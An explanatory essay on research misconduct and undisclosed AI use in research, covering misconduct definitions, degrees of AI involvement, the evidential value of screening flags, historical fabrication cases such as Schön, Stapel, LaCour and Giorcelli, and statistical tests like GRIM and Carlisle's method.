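# What scientific misconduct investigations teach about detecting undisclosed AI use in research

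## Misconduct, undisclosed help and the questions an investigator must separate

Research misconduct is dishonesty in proposing, carrying out, reviewing or reporting research. Most misconduct rules limit the term to fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, and most also require that the researcher acted intentionally, recklessly or with gross negligence. Journals, universities and public bodies have investigated such cases for decades. Since 2023 they have also had to judge papers on which an AI system did undisclosed work, ranging from correcting grammar to inventing measurements. AI systems now run experiments as well, so anyone relying on those experiments has to find out where a result came from and whether it is correct.

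### The three forms of misconduct

The most widely adopted definitions come from the US Office of Research Integrity (ORI), which oversees misconduct cases in research with Public Health Service funding. ORI (2024) defines fabrication as "making up data or results and recording or reporting them", as when a researcher adds patients who never existed. Falsification means manipulating materials, equipment or processes, or changing or omitting data or results, so that the research record misrepresents the research. Deleting the patients who got worse is an example. Plagiarism means taking another person's ideas, processes, results or words without giving credit.

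The definition of misconduct excludes honest error, differences of opinion, self-plagiarism and authorship disputes. The researcher must also have departed significantly from accepted practice, and done so intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Recklessness here means indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. The usual standard of proof is that the charge is more likely true than not.

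AI fits these definitions awkwardly in two places. One is the word "person", which in ORI's definitions covers individuals, organisations and other legal entities. A language model is none of these, so under the rule's wording an author who passes off a chatbot's paragraph as their own has not plagiarised the chatbot. The author may still have plagiarised somebody else, because models can reproduce text and ideas from existing works. The University of Arizona's *Generative AI in Research*, which summarises the AI guidance ORI issued in August 2026, mentions this risk.

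The other awkward word is "data". Language models sometimes invent citations to works that do not exist, known as hallucinated references. In May 2026 staff of ORI and the US National Institutes of Health, in a notice from NIH (2026), listed the presentation of such references as real among the acts that could constitute data fabrication. ORI's August guidance is narrower. A hallucinated reference may fall outside the definition unless references are themselves the data, as in a literature review. Denmark's national board took a broader view in two decisions of 2025 and classed AI-invented references as fabrication, according to the University Post's *When does an AI error become research misconduct?*

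Journals and conferences, universities, national boards and funders can all act on a suspicion, but their powers differ. Journals and conferences can question the authors, reject a submission, retract an article, or refer evidence of misconduct to the author's institution. The Scholarly Kitchen's *From Detection to Disclosure* (2025) lays out these steps for suspected AI use. Universities can secure notebooks and files, interview witnesses and dismiss staff, as Radboud University in the Netherlands did with one scientist (Voxweb, *Former Radboud University scientist manipulated data; the university launches additional investigation*). In Denmark and Sweden a national board decides serious cases, and the University of Borås' *Report of research misconduct* (2025) records one such referral. In the United States ORI reviews universities' findings, and federal sanctions can follow. Retraction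 Watch's *U.S. ORI's first finding of 2026* (2026) reports that for three years a former cancer researcher may take part in federally funded research only under supervision. Funders control the money, and under the rules in NSF (2021) the US National Science Foundation can end a grant, bar a person from reviewing, or exclude a person or an institution from federal programmes. More than one body may act on the same case. The University of Sydney concluded that several figures in a 2014 space-physics paper were "likely fabricated", and a retraction followed, according to Retraction Watch's *Another Sydney investigation of astrophysicist leads to retraction* (2026).

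### Four degrees of AI involvement

The term "AI use" is too broad for any of these bodies to work with. It helps to distinguish language editing, AI-written text, AI-generated data or images, and AI-conducted experiments.

Language editing changes a paper's wording but not its content. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) examines the AI-use statements of 160 papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference that now requires such statements. One statement lists "light language editing, readability polishing", which is among the mildest uses of AI.

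AI-written text goes further, because the model composes the sentences and often the claims in them. Replication Index's *Is Using AI in Science Really "Research Misconduct"?* (2025) opens with an unusually frank example. The blogger argued through a question with ChatGPT, had it summarise the discussion, lightly edited the summary and published it, explaining the process and taking full responsibility in a note.

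With AI-generated data or images, readers take the model's output for evidence. Northwestern University's *Research Integrity in the Age of AI* warns faculty with the case of a biology article that had passed peer review. Readers spotted that AI had produced its figures, which had meaningless labels and wrong diagrams, and the journal withdrew the article in February 2024. A data set openly labeled as synthetic involves the same degree of AI use but can be a legitimate research tool.

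In AI-conducted experiments, the system does the research work itself. One ICLR statement mentions an AI assistant that "executed the runs on the authors' hardware". Another describes a team of AI agents whose work alternated with manual review and ranged from planning the experiments to producing the main text and figures. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, grades them from assistants, through systems that complete one bounded stage alone, to closed loops in which each result shapes the next step. The survey also distinguishes automating research tasks from automating scientific judgement, as a system may be able to plan, run and write up a study without being able to tell whether it was any good.

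Real papers are often hard to categorize. Of the 159 statements that Leysen and colleagues could classify, 61 reported help with text and related chores at most, and 24 reported research work that the AI did largely on its own. Between these were 37 that mentioned code and another 37 that mentioned contributions such as ideas, analysis or help with proofs. Code is especially hard to classify because a script may only draw a chart or may compute the paper's central number. Some statements were also too vague for any reader to classify. "Assist with writing this paper" might mean a spell-check or a complete draft. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) likewise criticizes the stock phrase "AI was used in manuscript preparation" for leaving out what the AI did, where, how much, and whether anyone reviewed the result.

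Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, asked 109 computer scientists how necessary it is to disclose AI use for 21 research tasks. Respondents thought disclosure was usually necessary for generating synthetic data sets or proposing hypotheses, and rarely necessary for improving readability. They also thought it less necessary when a human did most of the work and checked the output closely. They disagreed widely, so the survey is better evidence of a rough ordering of tasks than of an agreed threshold for disclosure.

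### Four questions

Public argument tends to ask whether a researcher used AI and to read everything else off the answer. The blog post on Replication Index was a reply to two scholars, Guest and van Rooij, who had written that "contemporary AI is research misconduct". From the other direction, the publisher Frontiers ran *AI in research* (2026) under a headline urging people to stop treating every AI-related issue as misconduct. An investigator needs four separate answers:

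1. Did the researchers use AI, and for what?
2. Did the rules permit that use, and did the researchers disclose it?
3. Is the result true?
4. Who answers for it?

Surface signs often don't show whether someone used AI. A faulty reference may come from a language model or from a careless author. When critics alleged hallucinated references in a book by Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, she denied that the references were fabricated and spoke of "ordinary editing mistakes". Sweden's national board dismissed the case, according to Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (2026). Saved chat histories would settle such disputes far better than arguments about style, and the University of Arizona tells its researchers to keep all of them.

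The same use of AI can be acceptable in a conference paper but disqualify a grant application. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large publisher of computer science, lets authors create content with AI if they fully disclose it. NIH will not consider a grant application with sections that AI substantially developed. Mohapatra and Pruthi found that 35 of 65 leading computer science conferences had AI disclosure policies, but these gave limited guidance on when to disclose and what to include.

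Bor Luen Tang, a biochemist, argues in *Undeclared AI-Assisted Academic Writing as a Form of Research Misconduct* that failing to disclose AI use is, in principle, falsification, because the author misrepresents where the content came from and, if nobody checked it, how far readers can trust it. Tang would apply this even to AI language polishing that is disclosed in too little detail, but concedes that journals usually treat undeclared AI use as a breach of policy. The argument is much stronger for data than for prose. ORI's guidance already treats undisclosed AI generation or processing of research data as possible evidence of fabrication or falsification. But ORI defines falsification in terms of the research record, meaning the record of data or results that embody the facts of the inquiry, and an undeclared grammar check doesn't change those facts. Calling it falsification would require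 widening the definition, which may be what Tang wants.

Under ORI's guidance, disclosing AI use can help a researcher's defence, but a disclosed use that departs from accepted practice in the field may still be evidence of misconduct.

Responsibility always falls on a person or an institution. ACM does not allow AI tools as authors, and since December 2025 the National Science Foundation's definition of misconduct has expressly covered acts committed through AI-based tools, as quoted in Old Dominion University's *NSF has Updated it Research Misconduct guidelines on using AI*. But a researcher can be answerable for an error without being guilty of misconduct. In February 2025 the Danish board found AI-invented references in a research application and cleared the researchers, who had not written those sections and had followed their institution's review guidelines. Three months later it found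 misconduct by Hans Bonde, a former University of Copenhagen professor whose manuscript contained ten fictitious passages and references. The board gave weight to their number and to his experience. Bonde disputes the decision and has asked the board to reopen the case. Spector-Bagdady, in *The Need for Prospective Integrity Standards for the Use of Generative AI*, expects that generative AI may increase unintentional fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, so investigators may have to separate error from misconduct more often.

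The Times Higher Education opinion piece *Authors, reviewers and editors should not be left to endure AI anxiety* proposes replacing "Was AI used?" with the question of what intellectual work the author remains accountable for. That is sensible advice for an editor weighing an essay, but it is not enough for someone investigating a data set, who must know whether the measurements took place at all.

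Two invented cases show how far the answers can come apart.

Suppose a chemist measures the melting points of twelve new alloys and gives the figures to a language model, which writes the whole paper. The journal permits this if authors declare it, but she worries that reviewers will think less of her and ticks the box for "no AI used". A year later another laboratory repeats the measurements and gets the same values. The chemist broke the journal's rule and has to answer for a false declaration, but she made up no data and her result is true.

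Two psychologists ask an AI agent to clean and analyse a survey of 4,000 people. Their methods section names the model, describes each task and links to the complete logs. The agent reverses one answer scale, so "strongly disagree" counts as agreement. The psychologists miss the error in their checks, and the paper's main finding is false. Nobody concealed anything, and the journal allows this use of AI. The psychologists must still correct or withdraw the paper, but they made an honest error unless they knowingly ignored a risk of this kind.

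### Provenance and reliability

The chemist's case is about provenance, meaning who or what produced a piece of research, from which inputs and by which steps. The psychologists' case is about reliability, meaning whether a reported result is correct and would hold up if somebody repeated the work. A perfect AI text detector, software that estimates from wording alone whether a language model wrote a text, would catch the chemist but add nothing to what the psychologists had already declared. Repeating the work would reveal the psychologists' mistake, but it would confirm the chemist's numbers.

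Misconduct law puts more weight on how a result was produced than one might expect. Fabrication is making up data and reporting them, so a researcher who invents a measurement has fabricated it even if it later turns out to be right. A wrong result reached honestly is not misconduct.

The two properties are nonetheless evidence for each other. If no notebook, purchase record or instrument file exists for an experiment, the most likely explanation may be that the experiment never took place, and then there is no reason to believe its result. A complete record lets an outsider find an error such as the reversed scale. An overseer is a person or body that must decide whether to rely on research it did not carry out. For an overseer, checking provenance is therefore often the easiest way to form a first judgement of reliability, though it cannot replace checking the result.

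### What a flag is worth

Suspicion often begins when a screening test flags a paper, an image or a passage of text. How strong the flag is as evidence depends on three quantities. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of guilty items that the test flags. The false positive rate, *f*, is the share of innocent items that it flags. The base rate, *b*, is the share of all examined items that are guilty. "Guilty" here means only that the item has the property the test looks for.

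Suppose a journal screens *N* papers. Of these, *N* × *b* are guilty, and the test flags *N* × *b* × *d* of them. The remaining *N* × (1 − *b*) are innocent, and the test flags *N* × (1 − *b*) × *f* of those. The probability that a flagged paper is guilty is the number of guilty flagged papers divided by the number of all flagged papers. *N* cancels, which leaves:

P(guilty | flag) = (*d* × *b*) / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

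People often confuse this probability with 1 − *f*, the share of innocent papers that the test does not flag, but the two can differ greatly. A flagged paper is more likely guilty than innocent only if *d* × *b* exceeds *f* × (1 − *b*), so when guilt is rare, even a small false positive rate can produce more false accusations than true ones. The base rate also depends on which papers are examined. It may be low among all submissions to a journal, but it is presumably much higher among papers by an author whose co-workers have already reported missing data, so a flag on one of those papers is more likely to be correct.

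*Guidance Needed for Using Artificial Intelligence to Screen Journal Submissions for Misconduct* (2025) recommends careful review of every case that an AI screening tool flags, because such tools can increase the risk of false allegations. When ORI released its guidance, it said that the document likewise requires proof beyond AI detectors alone. The formula gives one reason for requiring more evidence. Another is that, for an AI text detector, *b* is the share of texts that a language model wrote, so even a flag that is almost certainly right shows only that somebody used AI. It doesn't show whether the journal allowed that use or whether the authors' data are real.

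## How invented results have come to light

In all five cases described here, suspicion began with people who worked near the research or had their own reasons to look at it closely. A flag from a screening test can also raise suspicion, but none of these cases began that way.

Invented results have come to light in several ways. Colleagues have reported what they saw in the laboratory or office. Other groups have tried and failed to reproduce the results. Readers have noticed anomalies in published papers. People have asked for the raw data and not received them. Others have contacted a third party that must exist if the study took place, such as the firm that recruited the respondents or the archive that holds the documents.

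*Scientific Misconduct and the Myth of Self-Correction in Science* (2012) examined a set of known frauds and found that whistleblowers with inside information had exposed most of them. The set was a convenience sample, so the finding may not hold for fraud in general, but it is consistent with how rarely outsiders see anything except the finished paper. A failed replication is limited evidence of fraud because the second laboratory may have lacked a skill or a material, and the original author can always say that it did. An answer from a third party is harder to explain away because the author doesn't control it.

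### Jan Hendrik Schön

Schön was a physicist at Bell Labs, the research arm of Lucent Technologies. From 2000 he and his colleagues reported that they could make organic materials behave as superconductors, lasers and single-molecule transistors. Other groups could not reproduce the results, and for a long time they wondered whether the technique was just very hard to master. Bell Labs managers heard of problems with Schön's work in autumn 2001 and blamed sloppiness and poor record-keeping, according to Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002).

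In the Schön case, suspicion of fraud came from matching graphs in different papers. According to Physics Today's *Bell Labs Convenes Committee to Investigate Questions of Scientific Misconduct* (2002), some Bell Labs researchers told Lydia Sohn, a physicist at Princeton, that a paper in *Nature* and another in *Science* looked oddly alike. The two papers described transistors made from slightly different materials, yet the random noise in their curves was the same at both ends of the voltage range, which does not happen in two real measurements. Paul McEuen of Cornell then found matching noise in an earlier paper on a third material, and he and Sohn later found two more sets of similar curves. The suspicions now covered six papers, and Schön was the only author common to all of them. He replied that he had mixed up two figures, and published a correction.

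In May 2002 Bell Labs appointed a committee of five physicists and engineers under Malcolm Beasley of Stanford. The committee had little left to examine, according to its *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct* (Beasley, Datta and colleagues, 2002). Schön had kept no systematic laboratory records and had deleted almost all his raw data files, reportedly because his old computer lacked memory. No working device survived, and the machine in Germany that had coated the samples no longer produced films of the same quality.

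The committee got electronic drafts of many of the papers, and these still contained the processed data behind the graphs. In the data for a paper on superconductivity in polythiophene, a plastic, two curves supposedly came from different experimental conditions, but one was the other multiplied by 3.96 at every point except one. Most of one curve for carbon-60 came from a mathematical formula instead of measurements. Schön admitted the substitution and told the committee, "I felt that a smoother curve would look much better." The committee found misconduct in 16 of the 24 allegations it examined, and Bell Labs fired him.

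Schön disputed several findings, apologised for "various mistakes" and maintained that he had observed the effects. The committee (Beasley and colleagues) wrote that without raw data, devices or witnesses, nobody could directly confirm or refute his claims. It had proved that the published curves did not come from the measurements the papers described, but this left open whether the physics was right. The earliest of the three papers with shared noise had appeared in February 2000, about two years and seven months before the committee reported in September 2002.

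### Diederik Stapel

Stapel was a social psychologist and dean at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, known for striking claims, such as that messy surroundings promote discrimination. Three of his PhD students exposed him in August 2011, but people around him had seen warning signs long before. Times Higher Education's *Black hole at heart of star's collapse* (2011) describes his usual method, as a Tilburg panel reconstructed it. He would design a study with a student or colleague, claim to run it himself or with an unknown assistant, and then hand over a processed data file, often entirely invented, for the collaborator to analyse.

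Most collaborators regarded this as a favour. When one student kept asking for the raw data, Stapel accused the student of questioning his ability and experience as a renowned professor. Colleagues called his data "too good to be true" as a compliment, and researchers who failed to replicate his findings concluded that they lacked his skill.

Stapel admitted the fraud and gave the panel a list of several dozen fraudulent papers. Because the list might have been incomplete, three committees, for Tilburg, Groningen and Amsterdam, examined his publications. Levelt (2013), who chaired the Tilburg committee, counted 55 fraudulent papers among 137 publications and reported serious evidence of fraud in another ten. Ten doctoral dissertations written under Stapel also relied at least partly on fraudulent data, although the committees found that none of the students had taken part in the fraud. Stapel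 expressed "dismay and shame" and apologised, but he denied having used young researchers for his own gain.

According to Univers' *Levelt* (2012), the first publication in which the committees could confirm fraud dates from 2004, seven years before the students came forward. If the committees' suspicions about older papers are right, the fraud went back to 1996.

### Michael LaCour

In December 2014 *Science* published an experiment by LaCour, a graduate student at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the political scientist Donald Green. They reported that a short doorstep conversation with a gay canvasser could lastingly change a voter's mind about same-sex marriage. When David Broockman of Stanford and Joshua Kalla of Berkeley ran a pilot for their own study, far fewer people agreed to take part than LaCour had reported.

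Broockman, Kalla and Aronow (2015) recount in *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)* that they hoped to use the procedures that had given LaCour his high response rate. They contacted the survey firm they believed he had used and asked for the employee they thought had worked on the project. The firm had never heard of the project and had never had an employee of that name. It also said it could not carry out many of the recruitment steps described in LaCour's paper.

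Broockman and Kalla found several statistical irregularities in LaCour's data and reported them to Green. He alerted LaCour's adviser at UCLA, who confronted LaCour. In a letter quoted in Spokane Public Radio's *An author of paper about changing minds on gay marriage seeks retraction* (2015), Green wrote that the data "could not be traced to any originating Qualtrics source files". Qualtrics is an online survey service that would normally have files from any survey run on it. LaCour said he had deleted the files. Green asked *Science* to retract the paper, and the journal did so.

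LaCour published a 23-page defence. He called Green's point about Qualtrics "implausible" because Green did not have the account's user name, and he refused to hand over respondents' contact details, according to iMediaEthics' *Mike LaCour responds to Fabrication Claims against Same-Sex Marriage Study*. Broockman and colleagues replied that nothing in the defence met their concerns. The journalist Jesse Singal, quoted on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, noticed that LaCour did not address the survey firm's denial. This should have been the easiest accusation to rebut, since one invoice or email from the firm would have been enough. The re-examination came just over five months after the article, according to the dates in UNC's *High profile study on attitude change concerning gay marriage*.

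### Aidan Toner-Rodgers

Toner-Rodgers was a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In November 2024 he circulated a paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, about the introduction of an AI tool among 1,018 scientists at a large, unnamed company. He reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials. The paper drew wide press coverage and praise from two leading MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor.

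The first doubts came from outside economics. According to the Wall Street Journal, a computer scientist with experience in materials science asked Acemoglu and Autor in January 2025 how the tool worked and how a laboratory he had never heard of could have made such gains. They could not resolve the questions and took them to MIT, which conducted a confidential review. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn from the preprint server.

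MIT cited student privacy law and did not publish its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which record led to its conclusion. MIT did not say in its statement that Toner-Rodgers had invented the data. By then, the paper had been circulating for about six months and had been submitted to a journal but not yet published.

### Michela Giorcelli

In 2019 the *American Economic Review* published a study by Giorcelli, a UCLA economist, of a programme that sent Italian managers to the United States for training after the Second World War. She wrote that 1,275 managers had taken part and that the programme had covered only five provinces. Her argument depended on the second claim. Ansell (2026), in *Performing the Social Sciences*, explains that American budget cuts had supposedly limited the programme to these provinces arbitrarily, so firms that had applied from elsewhere could serve as a comparison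 group, almost as in an experiment. In the study, the trained firms did markedly better than this group.

Davide Cantoni, an economic historian in Munich, first had doubts in 2023, when Giorcelli presented a study at a seminar there. He told Il Post (*C'è un grosso caso di frode nel mondo accademico*, 2026) that the results were perfect and the graphs very clear, but that falsified data had not crossed his mind. Afterwards he read Giorcelli's 2019 paper, doubted that too, and started checking its sources.

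In a comment that shares the title of the paper it criticises, *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers*, Cantoni (2026) reports that he could not locate the cited records on firms and participants. He also found no sign of a limit to five provinces, and he put the number of trainees at around 360. Il Post points out that one of the five provinces, Monza, did not become a province until 2004.

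When the journal sent these objections to Giorcelli, she supplied images of what she described as documents from the 1950s. The images became the strongest evidence against the paper. The quotation marks were curly, the letters took up different widths and the lines ended flush at both margins, none of which an ordinary typewriter of the time could produce. Each letter also had the same small flaws everywhere it appeared. Cantoni matched the letter shapes in one image to "1942 Report", a free computer font released in 2001.

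The journal questioned Giorcelli, then hired an independent font specialist, who found text from the digital era in nine of the ten images and thought someone had probably replaced text in the tenth. Daily Bruin's *Economics journal retracts UCLA professor's article, citing evidence authenticity issues* (2026) adds that the editor looked up the original sources for two images, and neither matched what Giorcelli had sent.

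The journal retracted the paper on 1 December 2026, seven years after publishing it. Retraction Watch's *Journal's investigation into paper finds modern text in images* (2026) reports that the investigation had begun nearly two years earlier. Giorcelli contests the retraction. Other economists have since raised questions about more of her work, and she had not responded to them by 7 December. UCLA has declined to comment, citing the integrity of its own evaluation, and has announced no finding of misconduct.

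### Why reading the paper was rarely enough

Four of these five bodies of work had passed peer review, some of it at the most selective journals in science. Donald Levy, who edited the *Journal of Chemical Physics* at the time of the Schön affair, told Physics Today that referees should not have been expected to catch the fraud. He argued that they have to assume good faith, because a referee who allows for fraud can hardly judge a paper. According to the University of Groningen's *Stapel fraud case a catalyst for integrity discussion* (2012), the committees in the Stapel case did blame editors and reviewers of international journals, along with Stapel's peers, and complained in their final report that almost nobody had noticed the impossibilities and oddities it listed.

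Both views can be right, because Schön and Stapel left different kinds of evidence. To notice Schön's repeated noise, a referee would have had to compare the manuscript with papers on other materials in other journals. An attentive reader could have noticed many of the oddities in Stapel's work in a single paper.

Famous cases make peer review look worse than it is. When a referee spots invented data before publication, the manuscript is rejected and hardly anyone hears about it, so the five cases cannot show how often review succeeds. They do show what a competent fabricator can get past referees, who judge whether the conclusions follow from the data. A person who invents the data can make sure that they do. Ansell describes economics seminars as a kind of debating club in which people try to outdo each other with arcane statistical objections. The problem in Giorcelli's case was simpler,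 since the programme does not seem to have existed in the form she described.

Sharing data and code would not necessarily have helped. The economist Leo Monasterio, who had once publicly called Giorcelli's article "magnificent", argues in *Como fui enganado por Michela Giorcelli* (2026) that her files could have been public, reproducible and open to audit without raising any warning, and that the AI models now used to re-check published papers would also have missed the problem. Someone who knew the archives found it by going to look. Monasterio is right about re-running the analysis, which only confirms that the numbers in the file produce the numbers in the paper. He goes a little too far about AI, since a model could check Monza's status as a province in public records without visiting an archive.

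Most of these inventions came to light because someone had access to a source the author had not prepared for readers. The Beasley committee had the data in old drafts, Broockman and Kalla could ask the survey firm, and Cantoni could check the archives. Stapel's students worked closely enough with him to notice that the raw data never appeared. Schön's co-authors had no such access. None of them witnessed his most important results. The senior co-author, Bertram Batlogg, had asked Schön himself for additional data and experimental details, and later acknowledged that this had not been enough.

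Missing records did not prove misconduct on their own, because honest researchers lose files too. Schön said his computer had run out of space, and LaCour said his data had been deleted. Misconduct rules determine how far an investigator may hold such a loss against the researcher. Suspicion grew when independent evidence was also missing or contradicted the paper. LaCour's explanation, for example, could not account for the survey firm never having heard of him.

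After invented results came to light, Bell Labs began to require its scientists to archive their computer files and visibly strike out anything they changed in them. The Tilburg panel recommended that doctoral candidates in psychology have at least two supervisors and collect and analyse their own data.

Discovery took from about five months for LaCour to seven years for Stapel and Giorcelli. One likely reason for the difference is how soon other researchers needed to rely on the result. Broockman and Kalla tried to build on LaCour's method almost at once, while few people had reason to open the files of the 1950s training programme that Giorcelli wrote about.

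### How much remains hidden

Surveys give a rough idea of how common invented results are. Daniele Fanelli, in *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* (2009), pooled earlier surveys and found that about 2% of scientists admitted to having fabricated, falsified or modified data or results at least once. About 14% said they knew of a colleague who had falsified data. The gap may arise partly because several respondents had the same colleague in mind, but it also suggests that some did not admit their own misconduct.

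In a survey of 6,813 researchers in the Netherlands, published in 2022, Gowri Gopalakrishna and colleagues tried to overcome that reluctance by using a randomised response technique for the sensitive questions. In a common version, each respondent privately rolls dice, and the result determines whether to answer truthfully or give a fixed answer. Nobody else can tell whether a particular "yes" was a real answer or a fixed one, but the researchers can still work out the overall rate. Let *p* be the chance that a respondent has to answer truthfully, *q* the chance that they have to say "yes" regardless, and *y* the share of all answers that are "yes". The true rate *r* follows from *y* = *q* + *p* × *r*, so *r* = (*y* − *q*) / *p*.

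Using this method, they estimated that 4.3% of researchers had fabricated data in the previous three years and that 4.2% had falsified them. These figures are higher than Fanelli's, although they cover a shorter period. Better protection for respondents may explain part of the difference, but only about a fifth of the invited researchers took part, and those who did may not be typical. The method also adds noise and cannot ensure honest answers. A few per cent is a reasonable estimate from both studies, but neither supports much more precision.

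Even 2% of working scientists far exceeds the number of known cases. One reason for the gap is that someone has to notice the fabrication, and a person who works alone, as Schön largely did, has no witnesses. Those who do notice may keep it to themselves. Scientific American's *Reluctance to act on suspicions about fellow scientists* describes a professor who had evidence against Stapel and asked a senior colleague in the United States for advice. The colleague told him he need not feel obliged to report it.

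Some cases may also come to light too late for an institution to investigate. UCLA normally applies a six-year limit to misconduct investigations, with exceptions such as an author's renewed use of the disputed research. The Giorcelli paper was already more than six years old when the journal retracted it. Martin Blume, editor-in-chief of the American Physical Society, told *Physics Today* in 2002 that *Physical Review* received 6 to 12 accusations of misconduct a year but hardly ever one of fabricated data, "although we don't know what's not being caught."

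Blume also wondered why anyone would invent a spectacular result, which others are bound to test. He could imagine a "true believer" who expected others to confirm it and hoped to get the credit. If the guess is right, the replications succeed and nobody has a reason to ask for the raw data. A fabricator with dull results is nearly as safe, because few people will try to repeat them.

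## Statistical and image tests for invented data

Readers with no access to a laboratory can still check whether its published numbers and images are possible. Real data meet constraints that someone inventing data may not know about or may forget. When a result breaks one of these constraints, something in the paper is wrong, but the test rarely shows whether the cause was fraud or a mistake.

### Means that cannot exist

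The simplest of these tests is GRIM, short for "granularity-related inconsistency of means". It checks whether a reported mean is possible, using only the number of answers and the fact that they were all whole numbers. Suppose a paper gives a mean of 3.47 for 20 people who each chose a whole number from 1 to 7. Their answers must add up to a whole number, but a total of 69 gives a mean of 3.45 and the next possible total, 70, gives 3.50, so a mean of 3.47 is impossible.

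With *n* answers, the possible means lie 1/*n* apart. For 20 answers, only 20 of the 100 pairs of decimals can occur, so an invented mean with random decimals will fail the test about four times in five. With 50 answers the chance falls to a half, and from 100 answers upwards every two-decimal mean is possible, so the test can't detect invented ones. Averaging several questions weakens the test in the same way, because 20 people who each answer five questions give 100 answers.

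An impossible mean can have an innocent cause. If one of the 20 people skipped the question, the true calculation might be 66/19, which rounds to 3.47. According to Allard's explanation of the test, Nick Brown and James Heathers, who devised GRIM, were able to apply it to 71 psychology papers and found at least one impossible mean in 36. They asked for the data behind 21 papers and received nine sets. All nine confirmed at least one reporting error, and three of the papers needed extensive corrections. GRIM is therefore good at finding errors, but if only a few per cent of researchers invent data, as surveys suggest, most papers that fail it probably contain careless mistakes rather than invented data.

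Jordan Anaya's GRIMMER test extended the idea to standard deviations, which measure how widely values spread around their mean. According to Allard, the test exposed many impossible results during the investigation of the food researcher Brian Wansink.

### Groups that are too alike or too different

John Carlisle, an anaesthetist in Torquay, England, developed a test for invented data in randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets which treatment. Papers on such trials usually begin with a baseline table that compares the groups' age, weight and so on before treatment. Chance alone should have produced any differences in this table, so statisticians can calculate their likely size.

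*On the incorrect use of Carlisle's method for dichotomous variables* (2022) describes the method's two steps. The examiner first calculates a p-value for each baseline variable, the probability that chance would produce a difference at least as large as the one in the table. If the allocation was random, these p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The examiner then combines them into a single p-value for the trial, for example with Stouffer's method.

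Suppose a table has five variables, each with a p-value of 0.9. One such value is unremarkable, since the groups will be at least that similar on one variable in ten by chance. Stouffer's method converts each p-value into a z-score, here about −1.28, adds the five scores and divides by √5. The result is about −2.87, and a table this well balanced would occur by chance only about once in 480 trials.

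Fabricators have a reason to make groups too similar, because a balanced table reassures peer reviewers. They may also make groups too different, because they don't know how much randomly assigned groups usually vary. *Automated detection of over- and under-dispersion in baseline tables* gives both explanations and proposes software to screen for either pattern.

The method's best-known success concerns Yoshitaka Fujii, a Japanese anaesthetist who published many trials of drugs against nausea after surgery. In 2000 Peter Kranke and colleagues wrote in a letter to a journal that Fujii's data were "incredibly nice", but he went on publishing for years. Carlisle, who was reviewing trials of the same kinds of drug, published an analysis of Fujii's baseline tables in 2012. When he and others later repeated it with a more accurate method based on simulation, 60 of Fujii's 158 trials had p-values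 below 0.01, compared with 86 in the original calculation and the one or two that chance predicts. A committee of the Japanese Society of Anesthesiologists found fabricated data in 172 of the 212 papers it examined, and by 2017 Fujii topped Retraction Watch's list of authors with the most retractions (Retraction Watch, 2017).

The evidence against Fujii was strong because the anomaly recurred in dozens of trials. The test is much weaker on a single paper. In 2017 Carlisle applied it to 5,087 trials in eight journals, with a threshold of 1 in 10,000. It flagged only 8 of the 72 retracted trials, seven of them Fujii's, and 82 of the 5,015 that had not been retracted. Journals also retract trials for reasons other than invented data, so these figures give only a rough idea of the detection rate, but they show that a normal baseline table is little reassurance that the data are real.

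An extreme result can also have a cause other than fraud. The *New England Journal of Medicine* investigated PREDIMED, a large Spanish trial of the Mediterranean diet, after its baseline table gave a p-value below 10⁻²¹. The patients were real, but staff had not allocated all of them at random, and one site had assigned diets by clinic instead of by patient. The journal retracted the paper and published a corrected version.

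The most serious statistical objection is that Stouffer's method treats the variables as independent. Taller people tend to be heavier, so if two groups match in height, they will probably match in weight too. If all five variables in the example above rose and fell together, the five p-values would contain no more information than one, and chance would produce such a table once in ten trials instead of once in 480. Some trials also use allocation methods designed to keep the groups balanced, and rounding distorts p-values. To allow for these problems, *Data integrity of 14 randomised controlled trials* compares the p-values in suspect trials with those in a large number of authentic trials, instead of with a theoretical even spread.

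Skewed variables, such as age in a trial of a disease of old age, may cause little trouble even though they break the assumption behind the usual calculation. *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample* cites simulations in which skew barely changed the distribution of p-values. Yes-or-no variables are a bigger problem. If 2 of 40 patients smoke, random allocation will put one in each group about half the time, and a standard test then gives a p-value of exactly 1. An examiner who expects p-values to be evenly spread would find such a trial suspiciously well balanced.

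The test also cannot show that a paper is genuine. Other researchers found no sign of systematic fraud in a set of spinal treatment trials and suggested that readers could generally take them to be genuine. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* objected that published figures can reveal errors and improbable patterns, but only an investigation can determine their cause.

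### What patient-level data add

Carlisle was also an editor of *Anaesthesia*, and his work there is the best available measure of how much raw data help reveal false data. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) covers 526 trials submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020. For 153 of them, he had individual patient data, a spreadsheet with a row for every participant. He found false data in 67 of these (44%), but in only 6 of the 373 trials without a spreadsheet (2%). He judged 26% of the trials with a spreadsheet and 1% of those without to be so badly flawed that he called them "zombie" trials.

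A spreadsheet has far more patterns to check than the few averages in a baseline table. Carlisle coloured repeated values, plotted columns in their original order to find recurring sequences, examined final digits and recalculated the published results. In one file with 536 rows, he found copied blocks after sorting the patients by age, height and weight. He had edited that paper through five revisions, and the journal had published it, before he saw the spreadsheet. Summary figures are sometimes enough. One manuscript reported 32 patient counts, all even. If odd and even were equally likely and the counts independent, this would happen about once in four billion trials.

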